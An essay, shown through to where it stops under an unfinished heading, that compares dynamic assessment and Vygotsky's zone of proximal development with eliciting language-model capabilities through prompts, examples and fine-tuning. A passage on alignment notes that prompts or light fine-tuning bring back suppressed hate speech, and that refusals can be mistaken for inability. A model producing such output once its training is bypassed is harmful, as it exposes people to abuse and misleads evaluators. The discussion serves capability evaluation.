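# Dynamic assessment and the zone of proximal development as models for what a language model can do with help

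## What does a test with help measure that a test taken alone does not?

In dynamic assessment, the examiner helps the test-taker and counts the response to that help as part of the result. Psychologists have used it mostly with schoolchildren, especially those whose low marks on ordinary tests they had reason to distrust, such as pupils tested in a second language. The method draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea, from the 1930s, that a child's unaided score shows what the child has already mastered but not what the child is on the way to mastering. People who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face a similar problem. A model often fails a task presented one way but succeeds when the tester adds an example or rewords the question, and it is not obvious which result describes the model.

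In an ordinary test, which psychologists call static, the pupil works alone, without feedback, hints or teaching. Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2007) note in *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups* that testers in this tradition often regard feedback as a source of measurement error. The worry is reasonable, because if one examiner gives hints and another does not, nobody can compare their pupils' scores. But Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) point out in *Dynamic assessment* that an unaided score assumes the child fully understood the question and was in a position to do their best. A child who gives up after an early failure, or who finds the examiner daunting, gets the same low mark as a child who cannot do the items.

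Right answers are ambiguous as well. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary question that asks for the meaning of "absolution". A pupil who has never seen the word can still answer correctly if they know "absolve" and are in the habit of working back from related words. Their mark then partly reflects schooling and practice with tests.

### Two ways of putting help into a test

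In one common design, which Sternberg and colleagues call the sandwich format, the examiner tests, teaches and then tests again. The pretest is in effect a static test. The teaching covers the skills the pretest required, either one to one or in front of a class, and the posttest is usually a parallel version of the pretest. The result is usually a gain score, which is the posttest score minus the pretest score.

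The other design, called the cake format, puts the help inside each item and needs one examiner per pupil. A pupil who solves an item moves on to the next, and one who fails gets increasingly explicit hints until they solve it. When the hints form a fixed series from vague to explicit, psychologists call them graduated prompts, and the score is the number of hints the pupil needed. Psychologists disagree about how strictly an examiner should follow such a script. Some reserve "dynamic testing" for standardized, research-oriented procedures, where the interest is in the test itself, and use "dynamic assessment" for work that aims to help a particular child afterwards.

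Suppose that two ten-year-olds, Ana and Ben, take a test of ten number series, with items such as finding the number that follows 1, 4, 9, 16. Working alone, each solves four, so they get the same score on a static test. The examiner then spends fifteen minutes showing them how to write down the differences between neighbouring numbers (here 3, 5 and 7) and look for a pattern in those. On a second set of ten, no easier than the first, Ana solves nine and Ben five, so Ana's gain score is 5 and Ben's is 1. If the examiner had given hints instead of a lesson, Ana might have needed one hint for each series she missed ("look at the gaps"), and Ben four, the last of which nearly gives the answer.

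In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (new English translation, 2017), Vygotsky describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven, meaning that each solves alone what seven-year-olds typically solve. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets no further than the level of seven and a half. The standard definition of the zone of proximal development, from the English collection *Mind in Society* (Vygotsky, 1978), is the distance between the level a child reaches solving problems alone and the level the child reaches with adult guidance or together with more capable peers. That distance is two years for the first child and six months for the second, though scholars dispute whether Vygotsky meant the zone as a measurement at all.

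### Four meanings of a higher score

Ana's five extra marks could have come about in quite different ways:

1. The help revealed an ability. Ana could already find patterns in differences, perhaps from puzzles at home, but took the test to be about multiplication tables, or lost heart after the first failure. The lesson removed the obstacle.
2. The help built an ability. Ana had never thought of comparing neighbouring numbers and learned to do it in those fifteen minutes.
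3. The help supplied the answer. If a hint reads "the next gap is 9, so add 9 to 16", writing down 25 takes only addition. The same goes for a posttest that repeats series the examiner has already solved on the board.
4. The test became easier to take. Ana knew the answer sheet by now, or had more time, and was no better at number series than before.

If Ana's higher score came from supplied answers or extra time, she would drop back to about four when retested alone a week later, on new series and with the original time limit. But the retest would not show whether the lesson revealed an ability she already had or built a new one, because in both cases she can now do the series alone. To tell the two apart, the examiner would have to know what Ana could do before the lesson, and the main evidence for that is her original four out of ten, which is the score in doubt.

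Whether help reveals an ability or only makes the test easier also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call the ability that a test's designers want to measure its construct, and they call score differences that come from anything else construct-irrelevant variance. Lifting a tight time limit gives a truer score if the construct is reasoning about number patterns, but it inflates the score if the construct is quick reasoning. Data about Ana cannot establish which of these the designers meant to measure.

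Advocates of dynamic assessment have not always distinguished between revealing a skill and building one. Sternberg and colleagues write that dynamic tests reveal expertise in minority pupils that static tests miss. They also write that such a test assumes pupils can start at or near zero in the skill and get everything they need from the teaching, which sounds much more like building. Both could be true, of different tests or of different pupils taking the same test, but a gain score of 5 looks the same in either case. Elliott and colleagues similarly object that writers in the field have treated "learning potential" (roughly, the capacity to profit from instruction), "trainability" and "cognitive modifiability" as synonyms, when each might need its own evidence to show that a test measures it. They also conclude that support for using dynamic assessment in classrooms still comes mainly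 from case studies.

### The same question about a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple, connected processing units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the model's mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Developers first train a model on a very large and varied body of data. They may then fine-tune it, which means changing the weights again by training it on a smaller, more specific collection.

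Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text the model responds to, and the model produces its answer from the prompt and the weights. (This sense of the word is unrelated to the psychologists' graduated prompts, although a tester could include hints in a model's prompt.) A prompt may include worked examples, such as three solved number series placed before the one to be solved. Models often do better with such examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, even though the weights stay the same.

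A tester can help a model by changing its input or its weights. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the prompt as a background condition. They compare it to the lighting in a room where someone inspects vases for forgeries. Bad light can spoil the inspection without taking away the inspector's skill. In their view, fine-tuning produces a different model, so a success afterwards is at best indirect evidence about the original model.

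They propose that a model has an ability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that anything like human effort goes on inside the model. An output counts as an attempt at a task when the task is the best explanation of the output. A tester can check this by altering the question. If the model is adding two numbers, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Their example of a failed check is a prompt that instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but the help in the prompt supplied the answer. If the tester changes 23 to 24, one would expect 57 again, so the model was not adding.

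The check is less useful when the help is real teaching. Suppose a prompt explains a newly invented cipher, and the model then decodes fresh messages correctly. Its outputs change with the messages, as they should, so they count as attempts at decoding. Read literally, the proposal implies that the model could decode the cipher all along and that the explanation was only a favourable background condition, like good light. A school psychologist who saw a pupil do the same would more naturally say that the pupil had just learned it. So even with a careful definition of ability, help that reveals an ability is still hard to tell from help that builds one, in models as in pupils.

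### Why the cause of a failure matters

A model might continue four of ten number series correctly when the prompt only lists them, and nine when the prompt adds worked examples. It may have lacked the skill and learned the method from the examples. It may have had the skill but misread the task, describing each series instead of continuing it. Or it may have had the skill and understood the task, but its training had disposed it to do something else, such as guess quickly. A missing skill calls for more training or a stronger model, and a misreading calls for a clearer prompt. If the cause is a disposition, the developer has to change what the model tends to do, and teaching it more about number series would be wasted effort.

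*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a guide for social scientists who use language models in research, argues that a single failure cannot support a sweeping claim about lack of capacity. It recommends looking for the root cause before choosing a remedy. The possible causes it lists include a task beyond the particular model's ability and the effects of alignment, the training developers use to try to make a model behave as they want.

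Alignment training gives the clearest case of an ability that a model has but mostly doesn't use. In one common method, people compare a model's outputs, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Models trained this way produce hate speech far less often, but Harding and Sharadin point out that a suitable prompt or a little more fine-tuning brings it back. They conclude that, for most abilities, this training changes how often the model attempts a task but not its success when it does. An evaluator who mistook refusals for inability would therefore judge a model harmless even though a suitable prompt could still make it produce hate speech.

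A further test can sometimes distinguish the causes of a failure. *DistressBench* (2026) grades language models' replies to people in crisis against a list of criteria. When a reply omits something it should contain, the omission looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. The researchers therefore took each failed criterion, found a reply that met it, and asked the model which message was better to send, without stating the criterion. In a second condition, they stated the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. For 85.0% of the lost marks, weighted by importance, the model identified the satisfactory reply when given the criterion but did not treat it as the better message without the criterion. For only 4.1%, the model could not tell the replies apart even when given the criterion.

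That is good evidence against one kind of inability, but recognizing a good reply is easier than writing one. When the researchers gave models their own account of what had been missing, the result met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. In some of the 85% of cases, the model may well have difficulty producing what it can recognize.

Elicitation is the general name for efforts to get a model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, tools or training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, a phrase that covers both revealing an ability and building one. Its techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers to keep the best. It estimates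 that the improvement can match that from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. The distinction between revealing and building matters little for the institute's main purpose, which is to learn how much the model can do with help, since a malicious user can write the same prompts and attach the same tools. It matters more to anyone who wants to know why the model failed without help, or what would fix it.

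A modest safeguard is to report an elicitation-relative ability, which is an ability stated together with the kind and amount of help under which it appears. An example is "continues nine of ten number series with three worked examples in the prompt, and four without". This wording leaves open whether the examples revealed the skill or taught it, but it keeps readers from taking four out of ten to mean that the model "cannot do number series".

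Published research often doesn't report what help a model had. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about what a model can do, made with no mention of elicitation, is a claim about one testing configuration. They imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, does badly at clinical diagnosis with no tools, web search or reasoning mode (a setting in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers). The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". In their audit of papers that evaluate language models, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a category. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on, so readers of the rest cannot tell how much help the reported score includes.

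## Did Vygotsky mean the zone as a measurement or as a guide to teaching?

Vygotsky used the zone for both purposes, sometimes in the same lecture, and he died in 1934 without settling how they fit together. His writing looks most like a report of measurements in *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development in Relation to Teaching* (Vygotsky, English translation 2011), which he gave as a lecture on 23 December 1933, according to *Zone of Proximal Development* (Zaretsky, 2024). He describes two ten-year-olds at the start of school, both with a mental age of eight. An ordinary examiner would stop there and expect the two to do about equally well. Vygotsky goes on to harder problems and helps each child by showing a solution, beginning one for the child to finish, or asking leading questions. With this help, one child solves problems at the twelve-year level and the other only at the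 nine-year level. Their zones are four years and one year, and he concludes that the children are not intellectually equal.

The two children in Vygotsky's example may not have been real. He says in the lecture that he studied them, but a similar pair later in the same lecture reaches ten and nine. In *The Problem of Age* (Vygotsky, 1998), a chapter from the last years of his life, he introduces the pair with "let us assume" and makes them eight years old. The two children with a mental age of seven are another version of the pair. The example is probably best read as an illustration of how the zone would be measured, not as a research finding.

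### Maturing functions

Vygotsky thought the extra years indicated which of a child's mental functions were maturing. By a function he meant a general capacity such as memory, attention or deliberate control over one's own speech. What children can do alone depends on functions that have already matured, and what they can do only with help depends on functions that are still maturing. He compared the matured functions to a plant's fruits and the maturing ones to its buds. A psychologist who counts only unaided answers will misjudge a child, just as a gardener who looks only at the ripe fruit will misjudge an orchard.

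From this comparison, Vygotsky predicts that what a child can do with help today, the child will be able to do alone tomorrow, provided the circumstances of the child's development stay the same. In support, he cites the American researcher McCarthy, who found in 1930 that children aged five to seven could do alone most of what they could do only under guidance at three to five.

Chapter 6 of *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky's last book, shows more clearly what a maturing function is. A young child says "Moscow" easily but cannot pronounce "sk" alone when asked. The same child uses the right case endings and verb forms without knowing they exist. Writing and grammar lessons teach the child to do deliberately what used to happen automatically. This deliberate control has hardly begun to develop when the lessons start, and it grows during them.

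This example includes both kinds of help. The child could already pronounce "sk", and a suitable word reveals that ability, so a tester who asked only for the bare sounds would underrate the child. The lessons also build deliberate control, which the child did not have before. Vygotsky was mainly interested in this control, which is one reason to doubt that he thought of the zone as a store of hidden abilities.

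### Why he counted copying as evidence

Examiners in Vygotsky's day did not count answers that a child had reached with help, because the child might have copied them. Vygotsky replied that people can copy only what they partly understand, so success after a demonstration is evidence about the child's own understanding. In *Thinking and Speech*, he uses himself as the example. If he knows arithmetic but is stuck on a hard problem, a demonstration will let him solve it at once. But if he cannot play chess, he will not be able to play a match even if a master shows him how, and if he knows no higher mathematics, watching someone solve a differential equation will not advance his thinking at all.

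Vygotsky used the word "imitation" very broadly. In *The Problem of Age* it covers whatever a child does with understanding while cooperating with someone else, including answering leading questions and solving a problem after an explanation, but not mechanical repetition.

The argument relies on experiments with chimpanzees by the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A sceptic could suspect that an ape using a stick as a tool had copied people, since one of the animals had watched sailors scrub the deck with brooms and pull things down with poles. Köhler found that apes could imitate only actions about as difficult as those they could work out alone. Vygotsky concluded that the ape has no zone of proximal development, because its level with help is the same as its level alone. He says Köhler overlooked this. A trainer can get an ape to ride a bicycle, but cannot teach it to solve harder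 problems for itself. With help, a child can go beyond the level they reach alone, up to a limit that differs from child to child.

Improvement after help was not enough for Vygotsky, because a trained ape improves too. To tell understanding from training, *Thinking and Speech* proposes looking at how errors decline. When a learner grasps how the parts of a problem are related, errors drop suddenly to zero and the solution stays learned. Under training, errors fall slowly over many repetitions.

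### Could a demonstration create the understanding it is said to detect?

If the same demonstration works for one child and fails for another, the two must have differed beforehand, so the argument succeeds against someone who thinks that anybody can copy anything. But the children may have differed in more than one way. The person who knows arithmetic and is stuck may have known the method without noticing that it applied, in which case the demonstration revealed an ability. Or they may have had only the prerequisites beforehand, and used the arithmetic they knew to learn the method by watching. Both cases fit the rule that people imitate only what they partly understand, since knowing the prerequisites is a way of partly understanding.

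Vygotsky's claim is better described as one about readiness, that the child is in a state from which a given amount of help leads to success. He did not claim that help uncovers a finished ability. He would presumably have said that Ana was nearer than Ben to mastering number series, which could be true whether or not she could have solved them before the lesson.

The speed at which errors disappear doesn't decide the matter either. Errors stop at once when a child who had misread the task hears it explained, but they may also stop at once when a child first grasps a principle. *Thinking and Speech* describes how a series of arithmetic lessons can lead to sudden understanding. Several lessons may do little for a pupil's arithmetical thinking, until one of them makes a general principle clear and the pupil learns everything after it differently.

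The differential equation example also shows that the amount of help matters. One worked solution does nothing for a person who doesn't know calculus, but two years of teaching would help many such people. The limit on what someone can do with help therefore depends on the kind of help and how long it lasts. Vygotsky insisted that a child can do more in cooperation, but not infinitely more, because the child's state of development limits what is possible. In his own theory, though, teaching changes that state. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, he calls the creation of the zone the essential characteristic of teaching. An examiner who teaches for long enough will therefore create some of the zone that the test was supposed to measure.

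Two of Vygotsky's followers, Galperin and Elkonin, saw part of this problem. As Zaretsky recounts, they accepted that children can do more with help than alone, but pointed out that this fits two opposite explanations. Teaching may drive development, as Vygotsky held, or children may develop by themselves and so become able to benefit from teaching, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right by recording what children of different ages do with help. Galperin and Elkonin argued that researchers should instead try to form a specified ability in children and watch how it comes about.

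Galperin and his student Obukhova ran experiments of this kind in the early 1960s. Five-year-olds who see two bottles with water at the same level say that they hold equal amounts. If the experimenter turns one bottle upside down, so that its water stands higher, they say that it now holds more. Galperin and Obukhova first had children measure properties of objects and taught them the ideas of a measure, a unit and a number. Afterwards, five-year-olds said that the upturned bottle seemed to hold more, but that nobody had added or removed any water, so the amounts must be equal.

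Zaretsky calls these results perhaps the most convincing evidence that teaching leads development. They do suggest that the lessons built a new ability rather than revealing an existing one, since Piaget had found the same mistake even in children of seven and eight. But the lessons may only have clarified what the experimenter meant by "more", and Zaretsky doesn't say how many children took part or whether there was a comparison group.

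Valsiner and van der Veer (1993), in *The Encoding of Distance*, think the difficulty of measuring the zone is one of principle. An examiner can observe functions that have already formed, but not functions that are still forming. To learn about these, the examiner has to guide them to their final form and look at the result, but by then they are no longer in the state the examiner wanted to study. Valsiner and van der Veer give the example of a child who learns to read with a grandmother's help. Reading was evidently within the child's zone for that grandmother's way of teaching. Nobody can now find out whether it was also within the zone for a father or a schoolteacher with other methods, because the child will not learn to read from the beginning a second time. If this is right, a test can show that a task was inside a child's zone but can never show everything the zone included.

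### What Vygotsky offered as data

To be worth measuring, the size of the zone should be informative about something besides the test, and Vygotsky reports a comparison meant to show that it is. He sorts pupils by IQ (mental age divided by actual age) into high and low, and by zone into large (more than three years) and small (less than two). If IQ mattered more to a pupil's progress, two pupils with high IQs should develop alike even if their zones differ in size. If the zone mattered more, two pupils with large zones should develop alike even if one has a high IQ and the other a low one.

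Vygotsky says the zone mattered more than IQ. Pupils with zones of similar size were more alike than pupils with similar IQs, both in how their IQs changed during schooling and in how much they learned relative to their starting points.

It would be an important finding, but the lecture gives very little to judge it by. Vygotsky says the study was on "a massive scale" and that one could have taken 40, 400 or even 4,000 pupils. He doesn't say how many pupils took part, which tests they took, how long anyone followed them or how large the difference was. Pupils with zones of between two and three years belong to neither group, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is.

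The lecture also compares children whose literacy matched that of their classmates with children whose literacy did not. This match mattered more than IQ to a pupil's progress, even more clearly than the size of the zone had. That complicates the first comparison, because progress depended heavily on how well the pupil fitted the class, which no test of the pupil alone would measure.

The size of a child's zone in years also does not predict when she will solve the harder problems alone. Poehner and Lantolf (2021), in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*, report an objection by van der Veer and Valsiner. Suppose a girl of four has a mental age of four and a half and, with hints, solves problems at the seven-year level. Her zone is two and a half years, and the natural prediction is that she will solve such problems alone in two and a half years.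 But people will go on teaching her, and by the age of five her assisted level may be well above seven, which would make the prediction out of date.

If the zone is to be a measurement, the most serious gap is that Vygotsky does not specify how the help should be given. *The Problem of Age* lists, in no particular order, the things an examiner may do: demonstrate a solution for the child to imitate, begin one and leave the child to complete it, have the child work with a more advanced child, explain the principle, ask leading questions, analyse the problem "etc." Vygotsky does not say which kind of help to try first or how long to persist. He also does not say whether a problem solved after a leading question should count for more than one solved after a full demonstration, though the question leaves much more of the work to the child. He says only that different researchers use different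 methods.

Without such a rule, the four-year zone and the one-year zone are hard to compare. The child who reached the twelve-year level might have seen complete solutions, while the other got only questions. Even if both had the same help, an examiner who stopped at leading questions might have found a one-year zone for the first child and a six-month zone for the second, and concluded that the children were much alike.

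### The zone as advice to teachers

In the same lecture, Vygotsky applies the zone to placing pupils in classes. He suggests that each school grade has an "ideal mental age", the mental age at which a pupil gets the most out of it. Pupils learn little if the class is too easy or too far ahead, and he proposes that the best gap between a pupil's mental age and the class's ideal mental age is the pupil's zone. He says a child with a mental age of eight should join a class whose ideal mental age is ten. Presumably he means a child with a zone of two years, because that class would be too advanced for the ten-year-old who could reach only the nine-year level with help. He concedes that the studies behind this advice dealt with individual pupils and lacked large statistics, but he ends by recommending the zone both for predicting progress and for assigning pupils to classes.

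In this scheme, the purpose of measurement is to guide teaching. The school finds out how far a child can go with help, and the teacher works within that range. *Thinking and Speech* gives the range two limits. Below the lower limit, the child cannot yet learn the subject. Above the upper one, the relevant functions have finished developing, and lessons no longer do much for them. Vygotsky's favourite example is writing, because schools teach it before children have the deliberate control it requires, and in his view the teaching develops that control.

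Other passages fit less well with reading the zone as a measurement. Vygotsky also says that teaching creates the zone. If so, a child has no definite zone until somebody teaches, and a different teacher may create a different one. In a lecture on play, which Valsiner and van der Veer quote, he says that play creates the zone too, because a child at play acts above the level of everyday behaviour. A child can play without help, and play produces no score. Valsiner and van der Veer conclude that the zone was a descriptive term and a rhetorical device, which Vygotsky used against colleagues who tested only what children had already mastered. Zaretsky notes that Vygotsky called his best-known definition "conditional", and reports a suggestion that he had simplified it for an audience of schoolteachers.

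Some of the disagreement among English-speaking readers may come from translation. In the familiar *Mind in Society* version, solving problems under guidance determines the child's level of "potential development". The 2011 translation has "possible development", defined with the help of tasks the child solves under guidance. Poehner and Lantolf argue that "potential" suggests an aptitude the child already has, whereas "possible" suggests what teacher and child might work towards. Their argument relies heavily on one adjective, but their worry about its effect is reasonable. Psychologists who took the zone for a personal quality looked for hidden ability in low-scoring pupils, and tended to treat abilities as already present when teaching might have created them.

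### Chaiklin's narrower zone

Seth Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, thinks that most uses of the term are mistaken. He rejects three common assumptions. The first, which he calls generality, is that there is a zone for every skill or subject a person might learn. The second, assistance, is that help from someone more competent is the essential thing. The third, potential, is that the zone is a property of the learner, and that a teacher who finds it will get the best or easiest learning.

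Chaiklin reads the zone as concerning the passage from one period of childhood to the next, such as from preschool to school age. He distinguishes an objective zone from a subjective one. The objective zone is the set of functions that children of a given age need to develop to enter the next period. It is the same for all of them because it comes from what their society and its institutions expect. The subjective zone is how far a particular child has developed those functions. An examiner who gives help is trying to estimate the subjective zone, and the estimate makes sense only with some account of what children of that age are supposed to be developing.

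Vygotsky's texts support this well. *The Problem of Age* divides childhood into periods and uses the zone to help find where a child is in that sequence. Vygotsky also distinguishes between teaching someone to type, ride a bicycle or play tennis, which relies on functions that have already developed, and teaching a child to write, which starts the development of new ones. Someone learning to type also does better with help, so if the zone applied to every skill, this distinction would have little point.

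Other passages count against Chaiklin's reading. The examples in the imitation argument are chess, arithmetic and differential equations, which are all particular skills, and the imitator is an adult. In *The Problem of Age* itself, Vygotsky extends imitation to everything that a child cannot do alone but can be taught to do. The figures of twelve and nine years come from tests of mental age, which mix many kinds of task and were not designed to identify the functions of a particular period. Chaiklin probably explains better than his opponents why Vygotsky cared about the zone, but Vygotsky is less likely to have kept to that meaning whenever he used the word.

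The difference matters for dynamic assessment because, by Chaiklin's standard, Ana's five-mark gain on number series counts as a zone of proximal development only if someone can say which function it belongs to and why that function matters at age ten. Otherwise, the gain may still be a useful fact about Ana, but it would have no support from Vygotsky's theory.

### Scaffolding

Many teachers know the zone through the metaphor of scaffolding, which Vygotsky did not use. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) applied it to a tutor's support in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*. The tutor handles the parts of a task that the child cannot yet manage, so the child can do the rest, and withdraws as the child takes over more. Combined with the zone, this becomes advice to teach tasks that the child can do with support, and then to remove the support.

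Valsiner and van der Veer object that this leaves out development. Suppose a task has three steps and the child cannot do the middle one. The tutor does that step so that the pair can complete the task, and stops helping once the child's ability to do it has matured. On this description, the tutor has waited for the ability rather than helped to create it. Zaretsky similarly complains that builders take scaffolding away when the house is finished, whereas for Vygotsky the help becomes part of what the child can do. For example, if a child asks how else to solve a problem, the adult can suggest that he ask himself that question. If he does so the next time, he has kept the help and not merely learned to manage without it.

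The criticism is slightly unfair to scaffolding. Valsiner and van der Veer quote a 1980 passage by Wood in which the child masters parts of the task during the tutoring, which frees the child to attend to the task's wider context. That description is compatible with learning from the tutor. The metaphor doesn't explain how the learning happens, but Vygotsky's remarks about imitation explain little of this either.

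Scaffolding poses a more practical problem for a tester. The tutor and child complete the task together, so unless someone records which steps the tutor took, the result is poor evidence of what the child can do. The tutor may have supplied the one step that mattered. Advice that works well in a lesson can therefore produce a misleading score.

### Assessing and teaching as one activity

Poehner and Lantolf hold that mediation, their term for help that an examiner fits to the individual, both promotes a learner's development and diagnoses it. They would therefore not accept this separation of lessons from tests. In their view, an examiner learns about maturing abilities by trying to develop them, and a teacher who helps well is also assessing the learner.

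Their main example is a study by Aljaafreh of three people learning English as a second language. A tutor went through the learners' own essays with them and gave help on a scale from 0 to 12. At 0 the tutor only asked a learner to find and correct errors before the session. At 3 the tutor indicated that a particular sentence or line contained an error, at 6 identified the type of error, at 10 gave the correct form, and at 12 added examples of correct use. The scale supplies the ordering that Vygotsky left out, at least for grammar. A learner who needs only a vague hint counts as further along than one who needs an explicit correction, even if both made the same mistake when writing alone.

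At level 1 on the scale, the tutor is present but gives no other help. Some learners who had said they could find no errors sat down beside the tutor and found some before the tutor spoke. A few also corrected them. This is a very clear case of help revealing what learners can already do, because no one had given them any information about English. Level 10 is nearly the opposite, since a learner who gives the correct form after hearing it from the tutor may only be repeating it.

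Poehner and Lantolf use such records to make predictions. One learner's responses averaged 2.6 for verb tenses and 4.3 for articles ("a" and "the"), on a five-level scale where 5 means that learners notice and correct their own errors. They predict that this learner will control articles sooner than tenses, even though the learner's unaided writing was poor in both. Unlike Vygotsky's example of the two children, this prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. They say that future research has to verify the proposal.

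Assessing and teaching seem inseparable during a session, because any hint that informs the examiner may also teach the learner, and the examiner cannot take it back. But an observer can use a record of what the tutor did to distinguish what the help revealed from what it changed. If learners find an error because the tutor has sat down next to them, it is reasonable to say that they could already recognize it. If the tutor explains a rule that is new to them and they then apply it to fresh sentences, the explanation probably gave them a new ability.

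The mixture does no harm to someone who only wants to teach, since whether the last lesson uncovered an ability or produced it makes little difference to the next one. But it does affect a score. If the examiner teaches during every item, Ana has had nine short lessons by the time she reaches the tenth, so her total doesn't describe her ability at any one point in the test.

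## Should help follow a fixed script or be fitted to the person?

Vygotsky never specified how an examiner should help, so psychologists who wanted a usable test had to decide for themselves. Some wrote the hints or lessons out in advance and gave everyone the same ones in the same order. Others trained examiners to work out what each person needed and offer it. Researchers in language teaching call the scripted kind interventionist and the fitted kind interactionist. The choice affects how fairly anyone can compare two people's scores, and how well they can tell whether the help revealed an ability, built one or supplied the answer.

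### A hint ladder, rung by rung

The American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed graduated prompts in the early 1980s. They wanted to know how much help a child needs to learn a rule, and how far the child can then apply it to new problems. The test designer breaks the task into steps, then writes hints that lead towards those steps.

Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019), in *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, used a ladder of this kind with Dutch children aged seven and eight. Each item shows four boxes, the last of them empty. The shapes in the first box change in certain ways to give the second, and the child has to draw the result of making the same changes to the third. The ladder has six rungs: two general prompts about how to approach the problem, three that concern the particular item, and finally a demonstration of the solution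 by the examiner.

Here is a simple item of this type. The first box contains two half circles and a small hexagon, and the second contains a whole circle and a large hexagon. In the third are two half ellipses and a small pentagon, so the answer is a whole ellipse and a large pentagon. A six-rung ladder for it might run as follows:

1. "How did you solve the last one?"
2. "Look at all the boxes again. What do you have to find out?"
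3. "Compare the first two boxes. What has changed?"
4. "The half circles have become one circle. What has happened to the hexagon?"
5. "Now do the same in the third box. Join the halves, and make the other shape bigger."
6. The examiner draws the answer, explaining each step.

Suppose Ben first draws a whole ellipse but leaves the pentagon small. He repeats his answer after each of hints 1, 2 and 3. After hint 4 he says that the hexagon has grown, but he doesn't enlarge the pentagon until after hint 5, so he scores 5 on this item. Ana makes the same mistake, looks again after hint 1 and corrects it, so she scores 1. A child who solves the item alone scores 0, and one who needs the demonstration scores 6. The examiner adds up the hints over all the items, and a lower total is better.

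Ana's correction is good evidence of an ability she already had, because the hint contained nothing about the shapes. At most, it let her know that her answer was wrong. Ben's correction is much weaker evidence, because hint 5 gave him both changes and he only had to carry them out. But a score of 5 understates what he did alone, since he had joined the half ellipses before he got any help.

A total score hides these differences. Over six items, a child who needs two hints on every item and a child who solves four alone but needs demonstrations on the other two both score 12. The first child mostly needed reminding, while the second had apparently mastered some items and could not do others at all. A tester who wants to know what the help did should keep a record of which hint worked on each item.

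Vogelaar and colleagues used their ladder of hints between a pretest and a posttest of 20 items each. They randomly assigned 36 children to two training sessions, with six new analogies in each, and 38 to mazes and join-the-dots puzzles that took about as long. The trained children improved more, but the other group saw no analogies between the tests, so practice on twelve more items could explain part of the difference.

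The study also shows that two scores from the same test can lead to different conclusions about who learns best. The researchers counted children as gifted if they scored in the top tenth on a standard reasoning test. These children needed fewer hints during training than the average-ability children, but gained about as much from pretest to posttest. The gifted children therefore had more learning potential when it was measured by number of hints, but about the same when it was measured by gain score.

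### Teaching between two tests

The American psychologist Milton Budoff used lessons instead of hints. *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2023) describes his procedure as following the sandwich format of test, lesson and retest. Budoff worked largely with pupils whom schools had placed in special classes because of low IQ scores. In one task, pupils arranged coloured blocks to match a printed design. During the lesson, the examiner showed them how to break a design into single blocks and check their work against it.

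Budoff then sorted the pupils into three groups. High scorers did well before any teaching, gainers did poorly at first but improved substantially, and nongainers did poorly both times. He thought many gainers had lacked suitable schooling and were not intellectually disabled. That conclusion doesn't require the lesson to have revealed a hidden skill with blocks, because learning the method in an hour is already a reason to doubt that a pupil learns slowly.

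In East Germany, Jürgen Guthke developed what he called learning tests. Some had the same three stages as Budoff's procedure, with the training spread over several days, while others gave the help in a single session. *Dynamic Assessment with Diagnostic Programs* (Guthke and Beckmann, 2003) presents his later Diagnostic Programs as a form of dynamic assessment. These programs were adaptive, so a person's answers determined which items came next. People who solved an item could skip ahead to harder ones, and those who made mistakes got hints and worked through easier items that led up to the one they had failed. According to *Testing the Internal Validity of Adaptive Short-Term Learning Tests*, the programs cover both a person's present ability and their ability to learn.

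Guthke's programs follow a script but also fit the help to the person to some extent. Two people may take quite different routes through the same program, depending on their mistakes, but anyone who made the same mistakes would get the same help. The designers still have to anticipate the mistakes.

### Changing only the conditions

In the late 1970s, Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl tried to improve children's test scores without giving them lessons or hints, an approach they called testing the limits. They used Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which each item is a pattern with a piece missing and the child picks the piece that fits. Six groups of children took the same items under different conditions. The first group followed the standard instructions. The second described each problem aloud while solving it and then explained their choice, and the third explained their choice only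 afterwards. The examiner told the fourth group whether each answer was right, and told the fifth group why as well. The sixth group both talked throughout and heard the examiner's explanations. Children who talked throughout and children who heard explanations both scored higher than those who followed the standard instructions.

The talking condition is probably the clearest example in the field of help that only reveals an ability. Nobody tells the children anything about the patterns, so any rule they use must come from them. Practice on a pretest can't explain the difference either, because the comparison is between groups. A child who hears an explanation of why one answer is right, however, may learn a rule that also solves the next item.

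Still, talking aloud may do more than remove an obstacle. A child who has to put a pattern into words may notice a rule for the first time, and would then have learned it during the test without anyone's help. As with a time limit, whether talking aloud inflates the score depends on what the test is supposed to measure. It does if Raven's matrices are also meant to measure whether children attend to a problem properly without being told to.

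### Help worked out on the spot

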